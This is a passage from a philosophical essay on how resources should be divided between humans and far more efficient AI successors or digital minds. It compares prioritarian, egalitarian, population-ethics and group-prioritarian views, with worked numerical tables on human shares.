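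Both rules have some appeal, but they would have opposite effects in the standing case, where everyone has enough and the surplus is vast. The ventilator rule seems to allow a rich world to favour those who use resources less efficiently, so it would increase the human share. The crisis rule would reduce that share, and it is close to the idea behind the negative thesis, that priority is a response to need. Both rules depart from Parfit's prioritarianism, because they make the weight of a benefit to one person depend on how well off other people are.

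### If the weights have a floor

All the results above assume that the priority weight keeps falling towards zero as people become better off. Many people will find the consequences hard to accept. At γ = 1, a benefit to someone a million times better off than a human counts a millionth as much, so one more good year for that being matters about as much as half a minute for the human. At γ = 2, the year matters about as much as thirty millionths of a second. A prioritarian might well object that a good year should count for at least, say, a hundredth of what it would count for a human at T, however fortunate the being who gets it.

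With this floor, humans have no claim to the surplus once k is large enough. Above T, a human's weight is at most 100 times a successor's. If k is 1,000, the successor's gain is always 1,000 times the human's, so the human fails the test for every unit of the surplus, no matter how much better off the successors become or how many resources there are. More generally, whenever the weights above T stay between fixed bounds, successors take the whole surplus once k exceeds the ratio of the upper bound to the lower one.

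A floor is easy to introduce without noticing. Crisp's chocolates example used weights that fell from 100 at the bottom of the scale to 1 at the top. If the weight stayed at 1 for everyone beyond the top, the ratio could never exceed 100. Combining priority with a little concern for total welfare also creates a floor. Suppose each unit of welfare has a constant weight of 0.01, plus a priority weight that is 1 at T and falls towards zero above it. A human's combined weight is then at most 1.01, and a successor's is at least 0.01. The ratio can't exceed 101, so at a k of 1,000 the successors take everything, even though the constant weight is only 0.01.

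This floor on the weights has the opposite effect to an upper bound on the moral significance of benefits. Nojoumian's *Partial aggregation for prioritarians* uses "bounded prioritarianism" for views with such an upper bound. On these views, a benefit to one person can do only so much good, however large it is. With a floor, each further unit of welfare is worth at least a fixed amount, so the value of ever larger benefits grows without limit. As long as the number of successors stays fixed, humans would do much better under the upper bound than under the floor.

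We can learn little about whether there is a floor from our intuitions about sharing between people. A better-off person rarely gains a hundred times as much as a worse-off person from the same resources, so a floor of one hundredth would seldom change a decision. But when k is 1,000, a floor of that size leaves a human with nothing beyond T.

### When extra resources do less for humans

So far we have assumed that doubling a human's resources doubles their welfare. This clearly overstates how much humans gain, since someone who already has 1,000 times what they need would probably gain little from having 2,000 times as much. Whether these diminishing returns reduce what humans get again depends on γ.

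Suppose that human welfare rises only with the square root of resources, so that a human with 100 T is ten times as well off as one with T, while successors' welfare still rises linearly. Let k be the successor's advantage when each has T. As before, k and n are both 1,000, and total resources are a billion times what human sufficiency requires.

| γ | Human share, steady returns | Human share, diminishing returns |
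|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.0001% (1,000 T each) | 0.000004% (40 T each) |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 3% | 79% |
| Absolute priority | 50% | more than 99.99% |

With weak priority, each human drops from 1,000 T to about 40 T. With γ = 2, humans' share of all resources rises from 3 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

Diminishing returns weaken a human's claim because the next unit adds less to the human's welfare. But they also keep humans worse off, so whatever the unit does add has more weight. Adler and Treich's work on consumption shows how these effects combine. They use a second number, α, for how fast the benefit of extra consumption declines, with 0 for steady returns and 1/2 for the square root. The moral value of a further unit of resources then falls at a rate of α + γ(1−α), a weighted average of 1 and γ. Diminishing returns move this rate towards 1, so a human's claim weakens faster as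 the human's holdings grow if γ is 1/2, and more slowly if γ is 2.

The 79 per cent figure favours humans, but it is at least as much a problem for the view that γ is 2. Each human would have some 790 million times T and would be about 28,000 times as well off as at T. Each successor would still be several thousand times better off than each human. Most of the world's resources would go to humans because they remained worse off, even though they had long since stopped gaining much from more. Ordinary prioritarians face a smaller version of this problem when they consider an expensive treatment that helps a very ill patient only slightly.

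Even strong priority to the worse off can't justify giving humans more resources once these stop improving their lives. Suppose a human reached the best life open to humans at 100 T. No priority weight would then favor giving that person more, because the gain would be zero. Humans would stop at 100 T even under leximin, and the successors would get the rest. The large human shares in the lower half of the table therefore depend on more resources always improving human lives at least slightly.

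### What could justify a value of γ

These figures are illustrative, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one row to another. Adler and Treich treat γ as an ethical judgement and warn against confusing it with aversion to risk, which economists can estimate from people's choices. Someone may turn down a fair gamble on their own income because losing the money would hurt more than winning the same amount would help. Their choice then reflects how income affects their own welfare, whereas priority concerns how to weigh equal amounts of welfare for different people. A person who turns down such gambles might care about priority a great deal or not at all.

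One way to find a value for γ is to take a simple choice and work out which values it allows. Adler and Norheim retell a case from Thomas Nagel, with numbers added by Parfit. A parent has a healthy child and a child with a serious health condition, and can move to the city or to a suburb. In the city, where the second child can be treated, the healthy child would be at 20 and the other at 10. In the suburb, the healthy child would be at 25 and the other at 9. Choosing the city over the suburb leaves the healthy child five units worse off and the other one unit better off. Under the power formula, the city is the better choice only if γ is above about 1.9.

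A parent who would choose the city therefore seems to have a view about the standing case as well. At γ = 1.9, with k and n at 1,000, steady returns and no floor, humans should get about 2.6 per cent of all resources, or roughly 250 T each. There are good reasons to resist this inference. Parents have special duties to a sick child, which might explain the choice without appeal to priority. The second child may also have less than enough, whereas every human in the standing case has enough. Someone who accepts the shift thesis can hold that γ is 1.9 below T and much lower above it.

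The power formula requires this extrapolation because it depends only on ratios. It gives someone at 9 the same priority over someone at 25 as it gives someone at 9,000 over someone at 25,000. Adler and Treich count this in its favour. They point out that multiplying every welfare number by the same amount leaves all comparisons of levels, differences and ratios unchanged, and that it is hard to see what further fact about welfare could justify a different ranking. This is a good argument for the power formula if a single formula has to cover every level, but it is weaker against someone who thinks that having enough is itself morally important.

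Another problem with high values of γ is that, when γ is above 1, benefits to a person who starts from a given level can add only a limited amount of moral value. Suppose two people are both at 100 and γ is 2. The moral value of each life is then −1/100, and since the value of a life never reaches zero, any benefit to the second person adds less than 1/100. Cutting the first person from 100 to 50 loses exactly 1/100, so no benefit to the second person, however large, could justify halving the first person's welfare. This is perhaps acceptable if 50 is a poor life, but the result holds from any starting level, including one at which half of what the person has would still be a wonderful life.

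At γ = 5.7, the value needed to make the successor pay for the repairs, a 14 per cent loss of welfare outweighs any benefit to another person who started at the same level. Most people who want the successor to pay would probably not accept this. If so, either their reaction to the bills is mistaken or priority doesn't explain it. In the second case, they may be responding to the unfairness of charging the same person repeatedly. At γ = 1 there is no such limit, and doubling one person's welfare exactly makes up for halving the other's. That seems more reasonable among people who are doing well, but a parent with γ = 1 would have to choose the suburb.

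Lumer, in *Prioritarian Welfare Functions*, argues instead that exponential functions suit prioritarian intuitions particularly well, and uses empirical findings to set the degree of priority. On a simple exponential rule, the weight of a benefit halves each time a person's welfare rises by some fixed amount. The relative weight of benefits to two people then depends on the absolute gap between their welfare levels rather than the ratio. With k at 1,000, successors should be better off than humans by about ten times that fixed amount, since halving a weight ten times divides it by roughly 1,000.

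In the standing case, with 1,000 successors per human, an exponential rule could give humans almost nothing extra or almost half of everything, depending on how fast the weight falls. If the weight halves each time welfare rises by the amount a human has at T, each human gets nearly 5,000 T, about as much as under leximin. If halving the weight takes a rise 1,000 times as large, each human gets about 17 T. If it takes a rise 2,000 times as large, each human gets only the guaranteed T. Abundance also matters in a way it does not under the power formula. The welfare gap between humans and successors stays the same size as resources grow, so it shrinks relative to their welfare, and with these numbers the human share approaches one half however slowly the weight falls. The rule fails Adler and Treich's test, because doubling every welfare number can change its ranking unless the halving step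 doubles too. Whoever adopts it has to explain why a gap of a given size is equally significant at every level of welfare.

The power formula requires a similar decision about where welfare starts. It uses ratios, which are meaningless without a zero point, and it can't rank outcomes in which anyone falls below zero. Priority also becomes absolute as a person approaches zero. Adler and Treich suggest placing zero at or below the lowest level in the outcomes being compared, such as bare subsistence, though they accept that this is disputable. The calculations above placed it at having no resources. Someone who treats T as the starting point for sharing the surplus could put zero there, and a human at T would then always have a decisive claim to at least a little more, which in the standing case at γ = 1/2 is one hundredth of T.

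Even with γ settled, we need a further premise to conclude that humans are owed the share the formula gives them. As *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) explains, philosophers generally understand prioritarianism as an account of which outcomes are morally better, and people are not always owed whatever would be best. One possible premise comes from Adler and Treich, who defend priority in terms of claims. They argue that if two people stand to gain or lose the same amount of welfare, the worse-off person has the stronger claim. On that reading, a human who gets less than the best division would allow has a complaint against whoever divided the surplus, because the resources went to a successor with a weaker claim.

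## What equality would give humans

Egalitarians, unlike prioritarians, object to inequality itself. Equality doesn't necessarily favour humans, even if successors live much better lives, because what it requires depends on what people should have equal amounts of. The usual candidates are resources and welfare, and humans would get very different shares under each.

### Equal resources and equal welfare

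If everyone should have the same resources, humans together get 1/(n + 1) of the total, where n is the number of successors per human, regardless of k. If everyone should have the same welfare, each successor gets 1/k of what each human gets, the same division as under leximin with steady returns. In the table, k is 1,000 and total resources are 10,000 times what human sufficiency requires, as in the standing case.

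| Successors per human | Human share, equal resources | Human share, equal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% (5,000 T each) | 99.9% (9,990 T each) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (10 T each) | 50% (5,000 T each) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% (0.01 T each) | 0.1% (10 T each) |

More successors mean a smaller human share under either principle. Humans would fall below T at about 10,000 successors per human under equal resources, and at about ten million under equal welfare. A higher k increases the human share under equal welfare but doesn't affect it under equal resources.

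Sen's *Equality of What?* (1979) gives the classic argument that people who get less from resources have a claim to more of them. Sen imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. A utilitarian would give the disabled person less income, because the pleasure-wizard gains more from it. The disabled person would then have less money and also get less out of it. Suppose the two share 100 units of income, and the pleasure-wizard's welfare is the square root of their income, while the disabled person's is half the square root of theirs.

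| Aim | Income (disabled person, pleasure-wizard) | Welfare (disabled person, pleasure-wizard) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total welfare | 20, 80 | 2.2, 8.9 |
| Equal income | 50, 50 | 3.5, 7.1 |
| Equal welfare | 80, 20 | 4.5, 4.5 |

Money does less for the disabled person, which reduces their income in the first row and increases it in the last. Compared with successors, humans are in a similar position. Sen points out that utilitarianism looks egalitarian only when everyone converts income into welfare equally well, because the division with the largest total then also makes everyone equally well off. He calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity". When k is 1,000, the division with the largest total no longer makes everyone equally well off.

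Sen claims only that a theory should give some weight both to one person's disadvantage and to another's larger gain, not that the disadvantage must always outweigh the gain. His argument concerns people who have less welfare and would also gain less from the next unit of resources, though he does not assume that everyone who is worse off would gain less. It therefore applies to humans only if the successors are already better off.

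### The basic income case

Shulman and Bostrom apply the idea of equal resources to a universal basic income, a common proposal for dealing with unemployment caused by AI. If digital minds had at least as strong a claim to the payment as humans and reproduced rapidly, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Suppose that keeping a human alive costs 365 units a year and running a digital mind costs one. With 1,000 digital minds per human, 1,365 units per human would support everybody for a year. Dividing that sum equally would give each recipient about 1.4 units, which is more than a digital mind needs but would keep a human alive for little more than a day.

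Shulman and Bostrom also consider unequal payments, rationed on an "equal-benefits basis". They mean the utilitarian rule that money should go wherever it buys the most benefit. If there were only 1,000 units per human, all of it would go to digital minds, because a year of life for one of them costs as much as a day for a human. The phrase could also suggest giving everyone the same benefit, such as a year of life. Each human would then get 365 units, and everyone would survive.

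*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes the argument about equal payments for letting equality of resources override equality of welfare. Many countries pay disability benefits that other citizens cannot claim, and few people consider this unfair discrimination. If humans need more to survive than digital minds do, a government could pay them more for the same reason.

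This is a good reply to the equal payment. In the example, there was enough for everybody, and humans starved only because the government insisted on identical sums. But it gives less support to a human claim on the surplus, because disability benefits usually help with the extra costs of a disability and do not aim to make everyone equally happy. Sen considers a disabled person who is as happy as anyone else, perhaps because of a cheerful temperament. Equality of welfare gives this person nothing extra, yet many people would still want to help with the costs of getting about. Sen concludes that equality of "basic capabilities" is what matters here, such as being able to move around, eat adequately and take part in the life of the community. Humans at T presumably have these already, so the comparison with disability supports bringing humans up to T and perhaps no further.

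Shulman and Bostrom make a similar comparison. They suggest that people might protect humans as they now protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. These examples have little in common. A state that supports a royal family is hardly compensating its members for being inefficient at turning money into welfare. If humans kept a large share on the same basis as a royal family, the reason would be custom or a promise.

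### Disability or expensive taste

A well-known drawback of equal welfare is that it rewards people who are hard to please. Someone who needs champagne and caviar to be as happy as others are with beer and a sandwich would get more money. *What Is the Point of Equality?* (Anderson 1999) describes how this problem divides egalitarians. Those who favour equal resources think people should take responsibility for their tastes and live within their means. Defenders of equal welfare reply that people don't choose many of their tastes, and that a paraplegic person's wish to move around is also an expensive, unchosen preference.

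An AI successor might regard the human need for a biological body as an expensive taste, like a taste for champagne. That would be unfair now, since nobody chose to be biological. The comparison would be harder to dismiss if people could safely become digital and some refused. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to human minds could destroy personal identity, and someone who refuses because they might not survive is not being extravagant.

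Ronald Dworkin tried to separate bad luck from choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) says his test for which misfortunes call for compensation is what insurance people would have bought before knowing their luck. Suppose someone has an equal chance of being a human or a successor, will have enough either way, and can decide in advance how much of the surplus to receive in each case. If they want the highest expected welfare, they will assign it all to the successor case, where each unit produces 1,000 times as much welfare. Only someone quite averse to risk would set aside much for the human case. So even if being human counts as bad luck, Dworkin's test may not require compensating humans for it.

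### Whether people who flourish can complain

So far the argument has assumed that a gap between humans and successors matters even when both are flourishing. Temkin's reason is comparative fairness, the view that inequality is bad when, and because, it is unfair. *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014) gives the example of one child getting a piece of candy and another getting two. The first child immediately protests that this is unfair, but may not be hungry or even want much candy. *Equality as Comparative Fairness* (2015) distinguishes this idea from universality and impartiality, which are easier to satisfy. A rule that everyone must have enough is universal, and a utilitarian counts everyone's welfare impartially, but neither requires people to be equally well off.

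The candy example is persuasive partly because an adult handed out the candy. Parfit removes this feature in his Divided World case, where the two halves of humanity live on opposite sides of an ocean nobody has crossed. Either one half has a well-being level of 100 and the other 200, or everyone has 140. Telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, can prefer the second outcome because it is equal. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only when someone has acted unjustly, so they find nothing unjust in the first.

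If humans and successors lived in separate galaxies and neither knew about the other, many people would probably find it hard to see what the humans had to complain about. The telic view also has an odd consequence for the standing case. Parfit thinks its natural scope is everyone who ever lives, so on this view it is bad if Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people are now. Humans at T would be better off than most humans who have ever lived. Giving them more would narrow their gap with the successors but widen their gap with those earlier humans, whom nobody can compensate.

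In the standing case somebody divides the surplus, so deontic egalitarians can object to how they do it. On one version Parfit describes, equality is the default, and anyone who gives some people more needs a moral reason. Humans would then have a claim to equal resources unless the successors' larger gains justified departing from the default. Some other deontic views are less helpful to humans because they require equal shares only of what people produce together, and only for those who contribute. On these views, humans would have no claim to the results if successors did all the work, just as children and disabled people who cannot contribute have none.

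### Levelling down

Suppose a human has a welfare level of 120 and a successor has one of 400. A hardware fault then permanently reduces the successor to 120, and the human gains nothing. A telic egalitarian has to say that the fault makes things better in one respect, because it removes the inequality. Parfit stresses that egalitarians can still call the fault bad overall, since they also care about welfare, but the levelling-down objection is that the fault is not good in any respect.

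Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, traces the objection's force to a person-affecting view, roughly that an outcome cannot be better in any way unless it is better for someone. There are independent reasons to doubt this view. The critique of Shulman and Bostrom notes that preventing climate harm seems good even if doing so changes the identity of everyone born later, so that no particular person is better off. Someone who accepts this has to give up the person-affecting view as a general principle, but can still think that crippling a successor achieves nothing good.

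Levelling down also shows that a larger human share need not benefit humans. Suppose there are 1,000 successors per human and someone destroys most of the surplus, leaving each human with T and each successor with a thousandth of T. Everyone would have the same welfare, and the human share would rise from 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent. No human would have gained anything. (Each successor would also need to have enough at that level, or the positive thesis would forbid it.)

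A transfer to humans is different because they gain from it. But when k is high, the gap narrows almost entirely because the successor loses. If k is 1,000, moving a unit of resources from the successor to the human gains the human one point of welfare and loses the successor 1,000. Total welfare falls by 999 and the gap narrows by 1,001. Suppose an egalitarian judges outcomes by total welfare minus some fraction of the gap. The transfer is an improvement only if that fraction is above 0.998, and if it is above 1, destroying the successor's unit is an improvement too. On this simple rule, anyone who cares enough about the gap to make the transfer is very close to approving of pure destruction. If k were 1.1, a fraction of about 0.05 would justify the transfer.

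Deontic egalitarians can avoid this result. Parfit suggests they could hold that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to others' level, but no claim that others be brought down to theirs. This is probably the most useful form of egalitarianism for humans, since only a benefit to them would satisfy it. It doesn't settle how much successors should give up for each human gain. As with priority, if successors would lose 1,000 times what humans gain, humans would need a very strong claim.

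### Standing as equals

Relational egalitarians think all of this is wrong about why equality matters. For Anderson, the aim is to end oppression and create a community whose members relate to one another as equals. For that, people need enough goods to "stand as an equal". Some things have to be the same for everyone, such as the number of votes each person has, but people need only enough of others. In the United States, for example, people need to be able to read English to take part as equals, but they don't need a doctorate in literature.

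According to Vandamme, many relational egalitarians require no further redistribution once people have enough to stand as equals, whereas comparative fairness requires a justification for every remaining inequality. Comparative fairness can therefore support a human claim to more of the surplus for as long as the successors are better off. Under relational equality, humans who have equal standing cannot complain merely because a successor is a thousand times better off.

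Anderson would probably also object to how the argument from poor conversion presents humans. She thinks that compensating people for inferior talents or lives expresses contemptuous pity, and that citizens should make claims on one another as equals. Humans who asked for extra resources because they were bad at turning resources into welfare would be making their claim as inferiors.

Humans could still come to need many resources to stand as equals. Anderson notes that some countries might require people to know several languages, so what counts as enough depends on the society. If successors debated laws at thousands of times human speed, humans might need expensive help to follow the debate or influence it. That would be a reason to raise T, but the claim to more would end once humans could take part. Successors could also meet that claim by slowing public debate, without giving humans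 anything.

Power is a harder problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some relational egalitarians care mainly about respect, while others want to make sure that nobody has unchecked power over anyone else. Successors who held 99.99 per cent of resources might be able to do as they liked with humans, even if they treated them with respect. Relational egalitarians have good reason to oppose this, but giving humans more may not prevent it. With 1,000 successors per human, even equal resources would leave humans with a thousandth of the total. Equal votes would not protect them either because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, democratic principles would let a large majority of digital minds control public payments and the rules of property. To be secure, humans would need limits on what that majority could do, such as rights it could not repeal or courts that could overrule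 it, and these limits need not raise any human above T.

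## What happens when successors can multiply

The calculations so far mostly held the number of successors fixed, which protected humans more than it may have seemed to. Under a prioritarian rule, successors who keep taking the surplus become better off, so their further gains count for less, until the next unit does more good if it goes to a human. But if someone can create new successors, the surplus can go to them without making any one of them very well off. Each newcomer can live well on a modest amount, and the next one's welfare counts for just as much as the last one's.

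Suppose a human at T has a welfare of 1, and each new successor gets the same resources as that human. If k is 1,000, each successor has a welfare of 1,000 and adds about 32 to the sum under the square-root rule. Spending the same resources on the human instead would raise their welfare from 1 to 2, adding only about 0.4. Each additional successor also adds about 32, no matter how many already exist. With 1,000 successors per human, this rule gave each human 1,000 T once total resources reached a billion times what human sufficiency requires, but if the number of successors is unlimited, humans get only the guaranteed T, however large the surplus becomes.

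Stronger priority to the worse off creates a different problem. At γ = 2, the formula gives every life a negative value, so creating anyone, however happy, would make the world worse. Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, argues that the simplest form of prioritarianism is untenable once population size can vary, and proposes several revisions. One possible repair, which *The welfare diffusion objection to prioritarianism* discusses, is to measure each life's value from a critical level, the welfare at which an extra life makes the world neither better nor worse. Suppose the critical level is the welfare of a human at T. At γ = 2, the resources that would double one human's holding could instead support 500 new successors, each twice as well off as a human at T, and this would do 500 times as much good as doubling the human's holding.

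A much higher critical level would protect humans. If that level were 100 times the welfare of a human at T, each human would get about 6 T before creating successors became the better use of resources. But every new human at T would then also make the world worse, which is a strange implication for a view meant to protect humans.

The successors might be badly off. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that firms could keep producing digital minds until wages only covered the cost of running them, and could delete outdated minds to free hardware for newer ones. Many successors would then have very short lives despite being able to live long ones. If that is a serious deprivation, they would be worse off than humans and would also gain more from the same resources, so priority for the worse off and efficiency would both favour helping them.

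### Ten successors for one human

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) assumes that the resources that sustain one happy human could sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being. The principle he calls Beneficent Replacement holds that replacing one happy human with ten such beings always makes a population better.

Suppose a universe can support 100 humans, who are replaced one at a time, each by ten successors. The table gives each human a welfare of 100 and each successor 10,000. If every replacement is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the best of these worlds has 1,000 successors and no humans.

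| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 99 humans, 10 successors | 109,900 | about 1,008 | 1,990 |
| 1 human, 990 successors | 9,900,100 | about 9,990 | 99,010 |
| 1,000 successors | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Each replacement removes 100 units from the total and adds 100,000. The average also rises, because the successors are far better off than the human they replace. Under the square-root rule, a successor's life is worth ten times a human's instead of 100 times, but ten successors replace each human, so each replacement still removes 10 units and adds 1,000. Hong points out that replacement would count as an improvement even under a rule that ignored all welfare above the best human level, because ten excellent lives would replace one.

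The ratio of 1,000 in this example combines ten times as many minds with 100 times the welfare in each, so the earlier complaint about confusing population size with efficiency applies here too. If each successor were only as happy as the human it replaced, total welfare and the sum of square roots would still be ten times higher, but average welfare would not change.

On these views, replacement is acceptable because it doesn't matter whose welfare it is. *The person affecting restriction comparativism and the moral status of potential people* calls the underlying condition Neutrality. Two outcomes are equally good under Neutrality if every person in one can be paired with a person in the other who has the same welfare, even if nobody exists in both.

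In the standing case, every existing human keeps T, so nobody may remove a human to make room for successors. Successors could still replace humans over generations if people created them with resources that would otherwise have supported new humans. Likewise, any surplus that could raise a human above T could create successors instead.

### The person-affecting reply

The natural reply is that nobody owes anything to a successor who doesn't exist. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". The strongest version of this reply relies on the person-affecting view that nothing is better unless it is better for someone, which also underlies the levelling-down objection. On that view, replacement doesn't improve the world if coming into existence doesn't make anyone better off.

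Hong shows that the strong view has to treat worlds with different populations as incomparable, which is further than its supporters might want to go. Suppose it instead treated a world of 100 humans and a world of 99 humans and ten successors as equally good. Making one of the successors happier would improve the second world, so it would then be better than the first. The view has to avoid this result, because nobody in the second world is better off than they were in the first.

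That causes serious problems in ordinary cases, such as the climate harm discussed earlier. In an example Hong takes from Parfit, exploiting the environment raises the present generation's welfare from 100 to 110 but leaves the people born later with 50, whereas conserving it would lead to different people being born later, with welfare of 100. On the strong view, exploiting isn't worse. On a weaker view, effects on particular people are one consideration among several. That can justify conserving, but it can also justify replacing humans, since the successors' enormous welfare may outweigh what is lost.

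A theory can be described as person-affecting and still count being created as a benefit. *Repugnance and replacement* observes that many person-affecting views would in principle endorse killing humans and replacing them with much better-off beings, even if the humans would have had excellent lives. The exceptions include presentism, which counts only people who exist now, and some views that count only people who will exist whatever anyone chooses. These views protect current humans better than later ones. As Shulman and Bostrom note, creating successors may change which humans are born, so later generations of humans could not complain that the decision had made them worse off.

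More fundamentally, the reply concerns only whether to create successors. Once they exist, they are people whom others can make happy, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that person-affecting principles then apply to them as they do to anyone else. Someone who had no reason to create a billion successors still has a billion more claims to consider if somebody else creates them.

The human share can then fall quickly. At γ = 1, each human gets 10 T in the standing case with 1,000 successors per human. If the number of successors doubles four times, that share would fall to about 0.6 T, and only the guarantee would keep humans at T. Making resources 100,000 times as abundant delays this by about 17 doublings.

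How soon such growth could happen is very uncertain. The median forecast in Caviola and Saad's survey was that digital minds' combined welfare capacity would match that of a trillion humans within ten years of the first digital mind. Some participants thought this would never happen, and the average among the rest was nearly 500 years. Participants mentioned energy shortages, government bans and weak demand as possible limits. Shiller expects demand to matter more than computing power, and notes that the number of humans may limit how many AI companions there are, but not how many simulated people or AI workers.

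It might help humans if copies didn't count as separate claimants. Shulman and Bostrom allow that an exact copy may be another instance of the same person. But Bostrom and Shulman's later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) proposes that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal. If so, two copies can suffer or flourish twice as much as one, even if they are the same person. *Eigenism* (2026) suggests instead that the strength of priority should depend on how irreplaceable the information in a mind is. A redundant digital clone would get almost no extra priority for being badly off. Its welfare would still count, though, so a trillion clones could outweigh humanity. Copies that learned different things would also soon stop being redundant.

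### Limits on reproduction

If humans lose their share because successors multiply, the obvious remedy is to limit how fast successors multiply. Shulman and Bostrom propose testing such limits by asking whether they would be acceptable for humans with the same powers. They imagine people who could put garden waste into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. At one baby every five minutes, one parent could have more than 100,000 children a year. Society would almost certainly restrict this, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs or by allocating permits under a quota.

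Advance limits of this kind seem to pass the test. Bostrom and Shulman argue that two beings can have the same moral status without the same rules applying to them, and the ease of copying software is a relevant difference. They also compare limits on AI reproduction to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the political speech of billionaires. Much of the objection to restricting human births concerns coercion over people's bodies, and stopping a company from starting more copies of a program needn't involve that kind of coercion. Enforcement could still be intrusive, because Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to monitor privately owned computers, and for a digital mind this could mean letting inspectors examine its brain.

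A bond would guarantee that each new successor had enough, but it would do little to protect the human share, because the successor could still claim part of the surplus on grounds of priority or equality. To protect the human share, the creator would have to provide the new successor's entire portion, or the number of successors would have to be capped.

Another possibility is to divide the creator's portion among the copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar for elections, where people who duplicate themselves might have to share their vote with the duplicates. This seems fair enough for exact duplicates, since each would remember deciding to make copies under that rule, but it is much less acceptable for new individuals. Ten siblings may have to split a parent's estate, but nobody thinks each has only a tenth of the usual claim to public schooling. If humans could produce children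 in reactors, people would blame parents who exceeded a quota, but most would still think the children had full claims. Limits therefore have to apply before successors are created, because reducing the claims of those who already exist would probably fail the test.

The test also doesn't determine how many successors there should be. Caps of 1,000 and a million successors per human could both be fair in form, but if everyone received equal resources, each human's share would be about a thousand times larger under the lower cap. Any cap would have to apply to humans too, or they could enlarge their collective claim by having more children.

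Many people who value new happy lives would regard a strict cap as a terrible loss. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on such views, failing to create super-beneficiaries would drastically reduce the value of the future. So a prioritarian who adds up the value of everyone's life, including people not yet created, can't easily support a cap for the sake of existing humans. Someone with a person-affecting view can, because the cap prevents new claims from arising and wrongs nobody who exists. If we accept both the cap and this view, the earlier results for fixed numbers hold again.

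### Priority between groups

Hong looks for a rule that would protect humans even if successors multiplied without limit. His proposal, group prioritarianism, adds up the welfare within each group and gives priority to the group with the smaller total. He thinks this explains why it may be better to offer a job to someone from a marginalised group than to an equally well-off and equally qualified person from a privileged one. It could also explain why people might save the habitat of 100 polar bears, worth 500 units of welfare a year, instead of building a mall that would bring humans 1,000.

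For humans and successors, the value of a division is g(total human welfare) + g(total successor welfare), where g is a function that rises more and more slowly. If humans get a fraction x of all resources and g is the square root, we maximise

√x + √(k(1 − x))

The next unit of resources does equal good for both groups when (1 − x)/x = k, so the human share is 1/(1 + k). This gives Hong's results of about 0.1 per cent when k is 1,000 and 0.01 per cent when k is 10,000. If g is the logarithm, k only adds a constant to the value of every division, so each group gets half. The earlier formula for dividing resources gives the same shares when there is one successor per human, because each group now counts as a single individual. A function with γ = 2 would give humans about 97 per cent when k is 1,000.

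The number of successors does not affect these results, because a trillion more of them would have to share what their group already has. This solves the problem that defeats ordinary priority. How well the rule prevents replacement still depends on g and on the size of the universe. In the universe that supports only 100 humans, replacing all of them would be better under the square-root version, because the ideal human share would support only a tenth of a person. With k at 1,000, the universe must be able to support about 250 humans before keeping one is better than keeping none.

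What the view implies now depends on what counts as a group. If each individual is a separate group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes something like utilitarianism. Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those that help explain large differences in welfare, and humans and super-beneficiaries clearly qualify. To exclude arbitrary groups, such as everyone with exactly as much welfare as Bob, he says we should consult our judgements about which divisions of resources are better. This method is reasonable, but it weakens the view as an argument for a human share, because someone who doubts that humans should get special treatment will also doubt that humanity is a relevant group.

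Successors could also belong to many groups. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. If there were 1,000 equally efficient kinds of successor, humans would get about 0.1 per cent of the resources under the logarithm, instead of half, and about 0.0001 per cent under the square root with k at 1,000. Humans could respond by dividing into nations or languages, since Hong treats Cantonese speakers in China as a relevant group. Both sides would then benefit from dividing into more groups.

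Hong's defence is that populations with different groups are incomparable, so creating a group never makes the world better. This principle avoids the result that slightly oppressing bald people could improve the world by splitting one population into two. But it also implies that the oppression doesn't make the world worse, which Hong admits is unsavoury. The principle also shares a weakness with the person-affecting reply, since it gives nobody a reason to create a new kind of successor, but once that kind exists, its group has a claim. Hong replies that we can't really turn each new successor into a separate group, because we would have to treat each one completely differently in society. That seems right for copies, but less convincing for minds with very different designs.

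He finds another case, "Neglect the masses", more worrying. The Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals, and the Masses are a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. A rare resource could either double the welfare of all the Masses or create one more royal with a merely acceptable life. If the Masses are numerous enough and g rises slowly enough, group prioritarianism favours creating the royal.

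The functions in Hong's calculations avoid that verdict. Suppose there are ten royals at 1,000, a billion people among the Masses at 1, and a possible new royal at 10. Doubling the Masses' welfare is far better than adding the new royal under both the square root and the logarithm. Adding the new royal is better only under a stronger function, such as γ = 2. But a milder version of the case counts against both the square root and the logarithm. One extra unit for an existing royal would outweigh doubling the welfare of 300 of the Masses under the square root, and of 99,000 under the logarithm.

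Humans could easily be the Few. If successors were extremely numerous but each miserable, they might still have far more total welfare than humanity, and the rule would then favour comfortable humans over them. Hong suggests measuring a large group more by its average welfare than by its total, which would help with this case. He also considers accepting the result, because a rule that always favoured the Masses might require humans to give everything to insects.

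### Group shares and human needs

Even if humanity is the right kind of group, its share depends on g, k and the number of groups, but not on how many humans there are or what each of them needs. The next table converts Hong's shares into amounts per human, again expressing total resources as a multiple of what it takes to bring every human to T.

| Function and k | Human share | Total 100 | Total 10,000 | Total a billion |
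|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, k = 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 T | 10 T | 1 million T |
| Square root, k = 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01 T | T | 100,000 T |
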